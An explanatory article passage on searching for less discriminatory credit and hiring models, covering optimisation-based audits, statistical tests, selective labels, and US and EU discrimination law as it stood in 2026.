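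The proof relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. The list 3, 2 and −5 can represent three kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay: 6 people from group A, 4 more from group A, and 10 from group B. If the groups are the same size, approving all three kinds closes the gap, because 3 + 2 − 5 = 0. The proof turns any list into such a lending problem. The lender's current rule in that problem approves just one person, so only a perfectly balanced rule would be fairer. No known method solves every subset-sum problem in time that grows only as a power of the input's length.

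The hard cases involve numbers with many digits, so this obstacle is less serious than it sounds. A lender with a list of actual people can add one kind of applicant at a time and record the best utility for each possible gap. The work grows at most as the cube of the number of people. A lender that accepts a gap within, say, 0.1 point of the smallest possible can round the numbers and finish sooner.

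Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas describe such an approximation. Their formal version measures closeness as a ratio. This doesn't help when the smallest gap is zero, because a gap within 5% of zero must be exactly zero. A fixed margin avoids that problem. They tested their method on simulated cases with only four or five kinds of applicant, few enough for a computer to check every rule. They stress that the result assumes full knowledge of the population, so it doesn't show that a firm could learn such a model from a sample.

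### Searching every linear classifier at once

In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search among linear classifiers, which lenders use in practice. A linear classifier decides by a weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression does. With 200 applicants and two features, a straight line can divide the applicants in at most 39,802 ways, so a computer could try them all. With 56 features, the limit is more than 10⁵⁰.

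They therefore write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. The weights *w* are of the first kind. For each applicant *i*, a variable ℓ*ᵢ* equals 1 if the classifier makes a mistake about that person and 0 if it doesn't. In the version they used for their experiments, the program is

$$\min_w\ \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad
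\begin{aligned}
&|\text{FNR}_A-\text{FNR}_B| \le \Delta,\\
&\text{FNR} \le \text{FNR}_0+\varepsilon,\\
&\text{FPR} \le \text{FPR}_0+\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

FNR is the share of repayers the classifier denies, and FPR is the share of defaulters it approves. The subscript 0 marks the lender's current model, and ε is a tolerance, normally zero. The program limits the two error rates separately because a limit on accuracy alone would let the solver replace false denials with false approvals, which cost the lender more. Model 2 from the first example would meet both limits, since it makes 20 mistakes of each kind, as Model 1 does.

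A further constraint ties each ℓ*ᵢ* to the weights. For someone who repaid, it is

$$M\ell_i \ge \gamma - w\cdot x_i ,$$

where *x*ᵢ holds the applicant's features, *M* is a large number and γ a tiny one. If the classifier denies this person, *w*·*x*ᵢ is negative and the right side is positive, so ℓ*ᵢ* has to be 1. For defaulters the sign of *w*·*x*ᵢ is reversed. Counting mistakes in this way takes longer than using a smooth stand-in, but it measures the real gap.

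The solver begins by allowing fractional mistakes, such as ℓ*ᵢ* = 0.3. This makes the problem easy, and the resulting gap is one that no real classifier can beat. The solver then picks an applicant and splits the problem into two branches, one where the classifier is right about that person and one where it is wrong. It keeps splitting, and drops any branch that can't contain a better model than the best one so far. At every stage it has a best model and a lower bound on the gap of every model in the class. If the lender's current gap is 14 points, the search might end in any of these ways:

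| Smallest gap found | Lower bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points | The fairest linear model has a gap of 3 points |
| 3 points | 0 points | A fairer model exists, and there may be an even fairer one |
| 14 points | 13.5 points | No linear model narrows the gap by more than half a point |
| No model meets the limits | – | No linear model matches the current one on both error rates |

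Gillis and colleagues call the first two results discovery and the last two refutation. The last result is possible only if the current model isn't itself linear. An auditor needs only the features, outcomes and group of each person in a sample, plus the current model's two error rates on that sample, so the lender doesn't have to hand over the model.

### What the audits found

Gillis and colleagues tried this on credit files from FICO, German Credit and the Adult income data. They used 60% of each dataset to train a baseline model, 20% for the audit and 20% for a final test. They compared men with women, except in the FICO data, where they compared people who had thin credit files with everyone else. They ran 18 audits, one for each combination of dataset, baseline type (logistic regression or random forest) and scenario. In one of the three scenarios, the lender tightened credit.

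The solver found a model with a smaller gap every time. In 14 audits it also proved within the one-hour limit, and often within minutes, that it had found the fairest linear model. The largest audit sample had about 6,500 people. Each extra person adds a yes-or-no variable, so a lender with hundreds of thousands of records might have to wait much longer or work with a sample.

The table shows the ordinary scenario with logistic regression as the baseline. Each cell gives the baseline's figure and then the alternative's.

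| | Gap in false denial rates, audit data | Same gap, test data | Defaulters approved, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult | 0.9 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 1.2% → 1.1% |

For the FICO data the solver ran out of time, so an even fairer linear model may exist.

On test data, the gap narrowed in 15 of the 18 audits. But the alternative also approved a larger share of defaulters than the baseline in 15 of the 18, although the program was supposed to prevent this. The alternative looked better on the audit data because the solver had fitted it to those people, while the baseline had been trained on others. German Credit was the worst case, with 200 people in the audit sample and 56 features. The alternative denied no repayers in the audit sample but 21% of those in the test sample,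 where it also approved nearly twice as many defaulters as the baseline.

A refutation is less vulnerable to overfitting. If the solver can fit a model to the quirks of the sample and still can't beat the current one, a real improvement within that class of models is unlikely, unless the current model happened to do unusually well on the sample. But a refutation can depend on a very small difference. Gillis and colleagues conclude that no linear model could replace the random forest on German Credit. In the ordinary scenario, the fairest linear model denied no repayers in the audit sample, while the forest denied 18%. The linear model failed because it approved 29 of what appear to be 59 defaulters, one more than the forest.

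### The range among nearly equally accurate models

*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) uses similar programs to find the smallest and largest gaps among all models of nearly the best accuracy, without listing the models. The method first finds the fewest possible mistakes on the training data. It then minimises and maximises the gap while keeping the number of mistakes close to that minimum.

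They also add a constraint that stops the solver from recording mistakes the classifier didn't make. Without it, the solver could make two groups' error rates look equal by counting false denials that never happened. The program that Gillis and colleagues print lacks this constraint, so anyone using it should recompute the gap in error rates from the classifier's actual decisions.

Langlade and colleagues studied two kinds of simple model. Scoring systems are linear classifiers with whole-number weights, and decision diagrams are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin. The tolerance is a percentage of the gap between the best model's error rate and that of a model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. If those rates are 16% and 22%, a 10% tolerance allows an error rate of 16.6%. A 1% tolerance allows 16.06%, an increase of less than one mistake in the study's training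 samples of 500 people.

The next table gives results for credit-card customers in Taiwan, averaged over five samples. Each range shows how far the share of men a model predicts will default can fall below or rise above the share of women.

| | 1% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, up to 15 weights | −16.0 to +5.9 points | −21.5 to +12.0 points |
| Scoring system, up to 9 weights | No such model | −12.4 to −0.9 |
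| Decision diagram, up to 7 nodes | −27.9 to +19.3 | −31.0 to +22.9 |

Decision diagrams with almost identical training accuracy could therefore differ by 47 points. Samples of 500 people probably exaggerate this difference, because a flexible model can fit such a small sample in many ways that wouldn't work on new customers.

With nine weights and a 10% tolerance, the whole range is below zero. Langlade and colleagues take this to mean that such a scoring system must predict default more often for women. But −0.9 is an average, and the standard deviation across the five samples was about 11 points, so in at least one sample a scoring system predicted default more often for men. The decision diagrams could favour either sex. A lender that cited the nine-weight result as proof of necessity would have to explain why it needed that kind of model.

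### Testing for improvement on new people

A solver's certificate covers every model in a class, but only for one sample. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a statistical test that reaches a conclusion about the population the sample came from. Its null hypothesis, the claim it tries to disprove, is that no permitted alternative improves on the current algorithm by the amounts the analyst specifies. The analyst sets one amount for accuracy in each group and one for the gap, and then proceeds as follows:

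1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use any search or training method on the first half to produce one candidate.
3. On the second half, test whether the candidate is accurate enough for group A, accurate enough for group B, and sufficiently fairer. Keep the largest of the three p-values, so that the candidate has to pass every test.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
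5. To limit false positives to 5%, reject the null hypothesis only if the median is below 2.5%.

The permitted class can include practical restrictions, such as a fixed number of places or a rule that a higher income never hurts an applicant. The analyst needs the outcome, features, group membership and current algorithm's decision for everyone in the sample.

Repeating the splits makes cheating harder. A plaintiff who secretly tried ten independent splits at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false success. If the p-values from seven splits were independent, their median would have less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of falling below 2.5% by luck. But real splits reuse the same people, so their results are correlated. For correlated splits, Auerbach and colleagues prove only that a large enough number of splits makes the test harder to manipulate than a single split.

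Passing the test can take a lot of data. In its strictest form, the test requires higher accuracy, so Model 2 would fail because it is only as accurate as Model 1 in each group. The analyst can instead allow accuracy to fall by up to 1 point. Suppose the two models disagree about 20% of each group. The analyst would then need roughly 16,000 people from a group in the second half of the data to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy in that group fell by less than a point. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 10%.

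Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the current algorithm is the fairest available. The sample may have been too small, or the search may have missed a better model. Auerbach and colleagues show that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the test will detect an improvement if the search method reliably finds one. If a lender's search was poor, its failure to reject is very little evidence that no fairer model exists.

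They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the 3% of its patients at highest risk in a care programme. They rejected the null hypothesis using linear classifiers, and found that the hospital could have made the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy. They couldn't establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without losing fairness.

### When the lender sees only some outcomes

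These methods all need repayment outcomes, which lenders usually lack for the people they rejected. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) propose two approaches in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The first assumes that among people with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. If a lender approved 25 of 100 such applicants and 20 of those 25 repaid, each approved applicant stands in for four people, so an estimated 80 of the 100 would have repaid. This assumption fails if loan officers relied on something they never recorded, such as their impression from an interview.

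The first approach also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. A lender that has always applied a strict threshold has no outcomes for people below it. It could collect some by approving a random share of the applicants it would normally reject, although more of those loans would probably default.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues can test the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. They compare the current algorithm with every possible rule based on the recorded features, so the result doesn't depend on how well somebody searched for a candidate. The test requires good estimates of repayment and approval probabilities, and with too little data it can fail to reject the hypothesis even if it is false. A rejection shows that a better rule exists, but that rule may break a restriction the lender works under, such as a fixed lending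 budget.

The second approach makes no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, and it measures accuracy as the share of correct decisions and fairness as the selection-rate gap. Liu and colleagues fill in each missing outcome as if the current algorithm had been right, which favours that algorithm as much as possible. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and its gap is no larger, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

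Suppose a lender's current algorithm would deny 100 applicants with the same features. Loan officers had earlier approved 60 of them, and 55 repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, approving everyone would be the right decision for 55 applicants, while denying everyone would be right for only 45. But if the officers had approved only 50 and 45 had repaid, then in the worst case only 45 of the 100 would repay, and we couldn't tell from the data which decision was more accurate.

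When no alternative passes, the current algorithm would be unbeatable under at least one possible set of missing outcomes, but that set may not be the true one. This approach also needs records of both repayers and defaulters for every kind of applicant, so it can't assess a strict threshold using only the loans that threshold approved. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test for it.

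## What discrimination law requires and permits

A lender that can find or compute a fairer model needs to know whether the law requires it to look for one and whether the law allows the method it wants to use. Disparate-impact law pressures firms to narrow gaps between groups, while the ban on disparate treatment limits how they can use race or sex to do so. In 2026 the federal government removed much of that pressure from consumer credit but left the ban in place, so a method that a lender adopted to reduce its legal risk may now increase it.

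### The case for a duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) base their argument on the second step of the disparate-impact test, where a firm has to justify its practice. They argue that a gap between groups isn't necessary to the business if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. They conclude that a firm should have to show it looked for such a model before it deployed its own. They would also write this duty into new regulations on algorithms, so that it applies whether or not anyone sues.

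They place the duty on the firm because it trains and compares models anyway. A rejected applicant usually can't tell that a gap exists, and would need the firm's data, computing power and expert help to build an alternative. If the search were left to applicants, its success would depend mostly on how much money they had.

The steps that cost a firm least come late in development. Black and colleagues call it practically trivial to add a disparity measure to hyperparameter tuning, at least as a tiebreaker between equally accurate models. New data costs more, but many firms train on a small sample of the records they hold and could draw a larger one. Better data may also raise accuracy enough to cover its cost. Sometimes a firm can change what the model predicts. The United States tax agency reduced disparity in its audits, without new data, by predicting how much money an audit would bring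 in instead of whether a return was fraudulent.

A firm would also have to justify its performance measure and its accuracy tolerance. Otherwise it could reject every alternative by claiming a vague effect on revenue. Searching for fairer alternatives wouldn't justify using a model that nobody should use. Tenant-screening systems rely on eviction, criminal and credit records. Black and colleagues consider these records so marked by past discrimination that landlords should give up the systems instead of looking for fairer versions.

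### Objections to the duty

Critics ask how much searching would be enough. Black and colleagues answer that the search only has to be reasonable, given the available research and tools, what other companies in the industry do, the firm's resources and the size of the original gap. Under this standard, a firm wouldn't have to search endlessly, find the least discriminatory model or balance its approvals by race, but it still couldn't know beforehand whether a court would accept its effort. Industry practice is also a poor standard if most lenders only remove one feature at a time. A stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose could help a firm show good faith, though only for the training recipe it covers.

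A firm may also search and gain little, for three reasons that Black and colleagues give in the shorter version of their article. An accurate model makes few mistakes, so there are few to redistribute. Nobody knows in advance which change to the model will reduce disparity most. And a thorough search may cost more than the firm can afford. A duty to make an effort makes sense when nobody can promise a result, but a firm could easily document a search that had little chance of reducing disparity. For example, a lender could train a thousand nearly identical models, document each one and keep its original model.

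The dispute over the burden of proof is older than machine learning. Under the usual three-step test, the plaintiff has to produce the alternative, while the proposed duty would make the firm deal with alternatives at the second step. Black and colleagues look for support in the history of employment law:

- In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that employers had to justify practices with a disparate impact by business necessity. A federal appeals court soon added, in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative would work as well with less racial impact.
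- In 1975 the Supreme Court described a third step in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, in which the plaintiff can still win by showing such an alternative.
- In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines under which an employer that validates a hiring test should also make a reasonable search for alternatives.
- On June 5, 1989, the Supreme Court made such cases much harder for plaintiffs in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*.
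- In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute. On alternatives, it restored the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, without explaining what that law was.

Black and colleagues read *Albemarle* as giving plaintiffs another way to win while still holding employers to what *Lorillard* required. This reading is possible because the Court never expressly rejected *Lorillard*. But the 1991 statute makes an employer liable if it refuses an alternative that the plaintiff has demonstrated, and an employer can hardly refuse a model that nobody has shown it. Black and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no court had ruled on whether there is a duty to search for fairer algorithms.

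A court could make the plaintiff's burden easier to meet, without shifting it to the lender, by ordering the lender to disclose the sample data and error rates that the audit by Gillis and colleagues requires. The plaintiff's expert could then run the search.

### How much an alternative may cost the firm

A firm may object that a fairer model costs more or predicts slightly worse. Black and colleagues conclude from past cases that an alternative doesn't always have to match the original exactly and may involve some extra cost. Official standards have differed on this. The wording for credit comes from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which deleted it. The two housing standards come from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

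| | What the alternative has to do |
|---|---|
| Credit, until July 2026 | Meet the lender's legitimate need about as well, within reason |
| Housing, 2020 rule | Serve the defendant's interest equally effectively, without materially greater costs or other material burdens |
| Housing, 2023 rule | Serve the defendant's interest with a less discriminatory effect |

Suppose a mortgage lender earns $10 million a year with its current model. With a fairer model, its adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.88, but it would earn $9.8 million. Under the 2020 rule, the lender would win if the judge considered the $200,000 difference a materially greater cost. Under the 2023 rule, which returned to wording from 2013, the plaintiff has to show only that the fairer model could serve the lender's interests, so a 2% drop in earnings wouldn't automatically defeat the claim. A judge could still decide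 that the less profitable model doesn't serve those interests. Under both rules, the plaintiff has the burden of proving the alternative.

A federal court blocked the 2020 rule before it took effect. In January 2026, HUD proposed to remove its regulation and leave the standard to the courts.

None of these standards gives a numerical threshold, so Upstart and its monitor had none to use when they couldn't agree on what made a model "meaningfully worse".

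The CFPB used to expect more of lenders than the regulation's text required. Its examiners expected lenders to search for alternative models, and Black and colleagues cite its instruction that lenders document the business needs each model serves and the standards for judging whether it serves them. Such documentation is sensible whatever the law requires, because a lender that has written down its accuracy tolerance before searching can't easily tighten it afterwards to exclude an alternative it doesn't want.

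### Which methods count as disparate treatment

The table lists methods for making a classifier fairer, ordered from the least to the most direct use of protected attributes.

| Method | Where group data enters | Does a new applicant's group affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished models | In comparing results for past applicants | No |
| Training with a fairness limit or penalty | In weighting past borrowers' records | No, unless group is also a feature |
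| Personal thresholds | In each decision, as a predicted group | Yes, through the prediction |
| Group thresholds | In each decision | Yes |

#### Choosing among finished models

Black and colleagues consider it lawful for a developer to look at race when comparing models on past applicants, because the chosen model doesn't use anyone's race to make decisions. They compare this to considering racial integration when deciding where to build a school, which even conservative justices have accepted.

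Two Supreme Court decisions seem to conflict with this view. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly everyone promoted would have been white. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed. Black and colleagues respond that those candidates had spent time and money preparing for a particular exam, while nobody has a legitimate expectation that a lender will use a particular model. The Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

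This reply is strongest when a lender chooses its model before anyone applies. A lender that scored a batch of applicants, disliked the racial pattern in the scores and switched models before sending out decisions would look much more like New Haven.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions policies under which race decided the outcome for some applicants. Black and colleagues point out that the Court decided the case under the Constitution, which doesn't directly bind private lenders, and that searching many models doesn't involve deciding anyone's application by race. They also cite the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who reads the decision as requiring governments to use race-neutral means but not forbidding them to notice a racial disparity and pursue the end of reducing it.

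The CFPB is more sceptical. It quotes a federal court in Louisiana, which drew on an opinion by Justice Scalia, to argue that changing a neutral policy because of its racial results is making a decision because of race. On this view, choosing Model 2 over Model 1 for its smaller gap is an intentional decision based on race, even though neither model uses race. The bureau also worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance their approvals by race, which would raise a constitutional problem because the government would be causing the balancing.

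Opponents told the bureau that it had given no example of a lender doing this, and some added that credit isn't a contest for a limited number of places. The second point is only partly right, because people can lose loans when a lender changes models. Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 kept the total at 100 loans but cut approvals in group A from 70 to 50. However, the people who lost loans can't show that they were entitled to the old model. The bureau presents its constitutional argument as a concern, and it hasn't banned lenders from comparing models.

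#### Training with group data

Black and colleagues are less certain about the legality of training that includes a fairness limit or penalty. They describe it as debated, and cite work by co-author Pauline Kim, who argues that discrimination law permits many race-conscious ways of reducing bias. One point in favour of such training is that two applicants with the same features still get the same decision.

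A critic could reply that the training itself classifies people by race, since in the earlier fairness penalty example a past borrower who repaid counted for 1.2 in group B and 0.8 in group A. But those weights apply to records of old loans, and changing them does not affect the borrowers. Lawyers at some lenders accept using group data to choose models but not to train them, though a guided search makes that distinction less clear.

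The criteria a finished model relies on may matter more than how the developer built it. Under the new commentary to Regulation B, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Because this includes "advantaging," lenders trying to help a protected group also face legal risk.

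The penalised model described earlier approved people without a steady income only in the north of a city, where most of group B lived. A court could well call that an intentional proxy, because living there had nothing to do with repayment. Records of rent payments are much easier to defend, since they can help predict repayment. A lender should therefore check whether each feature that narrows the gap also improves the predictions. This check is as necessary when searching many models as when using a penalty.

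#### Thresholds that depend on the group

Separate thresholds for each race are the clearest case of disparate treatment, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. Regulation B prohibits them in credit scoring. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The law professor Deborah Hellman, however, argues that the law sometimes allows an algorithm to use race, for instance to decide which other traits to consider, when this makes its predictions more accurate. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in one group and 80% in the other, a single threshold treats equally reliable borrowers differently. Her argument supports correcting the scores, but it gives little support to a lender that sets thresholds to equalise approval rates between groups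 that repay at different rates, and it doesn't overcome the explicit bans.

A lender also probably could not set each applicant's threshold using their predicted race without conflicting with the new commentary on proxies. United States lenders are therefore least able to use the most accurate direct methods.

The credit statute makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which can serve people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms. Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender with a written plan require participants to share a characteristic such as race. The 2026 rule adds prohibitions and conditions for these programmes, so lenders have less room for an openly race-conscious approach.

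### Federal law in late 2026

The change in credit law began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the order in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* as an instruction to agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many lenders that aren't banks, has also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

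Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording covers only disparate treatment. In its 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act largely because that act bans actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects. ECOA has no such phrase. The old regulation relied on congressional reports, including a Senate report that left courts free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

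Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed the change. Some pointed out that *Inclusive Communities* also recognised disparate impact under a second section of the housing law. That section covers mortgage lending and, like ECOA, forbids discrimination without mentioning effects. The bureau replies that a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers shows that Congress expected disparate-impact claims under that section. But the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the original section. This weakens the bureau's distinction between the section and ECOA, though it doesn't prove that ECOA covers disparate impact.

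Courts will ultimately decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, in decisions with little analysis of the statute's text, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

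The legal position now depends on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Main federal statute | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | ECOA | Removed from Regulation B, though a court could still allow them |
| Mortgages | ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Still available under the Fair Housing Act |
| Renting a home | Fair Housing Act | Still available |
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Still available |

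The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) stresses that the rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state law. HUD can withdraw its regulation, but that wouldn't undo the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act. Only Congress can repeal the employment provisions it enacted in 1991. But the federal employment agency told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, so workers who want to pursue them have to go to court themselves.

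Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, since other laws still expose them to disparate-impact claims. The bureau declined, writing that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. A lender that offers both mortgages and credit cards therefore has good reason to test its mortgage models, but no federal assurance about how it may use race data in its card models.

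### Lawsuits and the states

The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 to stop the rule's changes to disparate impact, special purpose credit programmes and the ban on discouraging people from applying (announced in Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

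In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and thirteen other states responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact remains enforceable and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. Because the group includes California, New York and Illinois, a national lender can't rely on the federal change alone. The guidance explains existing law and creates no new duties, so it doesn't settle whether a firm has to search for a fairer model. It does, however, describe unjustified disparate impact as harm that persists even when less harmful options are available.

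Some state rules address testing more directly. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer tested an automated system for bias, or failed to, is relevant if someone sues. The regulations give employers a reason to search for fairer models and keep records, but they don't specify a method.

*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's claim that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If the courts accept that argument, it could threaten even the mildest method, choosing among finished models. Courts that reject it may have to explain which ways of narrowing a gap are race-conscious in the sense the law forbids, which would give lenders some guidance.

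### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers before anyone complains. It classes systems for credit scoring and hiring as high-risk, and their developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, but the Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do. The developer must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties and delete it after correcting the bias. Sex and age aren't in the sensitive category, so testing for gaps between men and women doesn't need the exception. The exception covers only the use of the data, so a lender that set a different threshold for each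 ethnic group would still be subject to EU discrimination law. The duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring.
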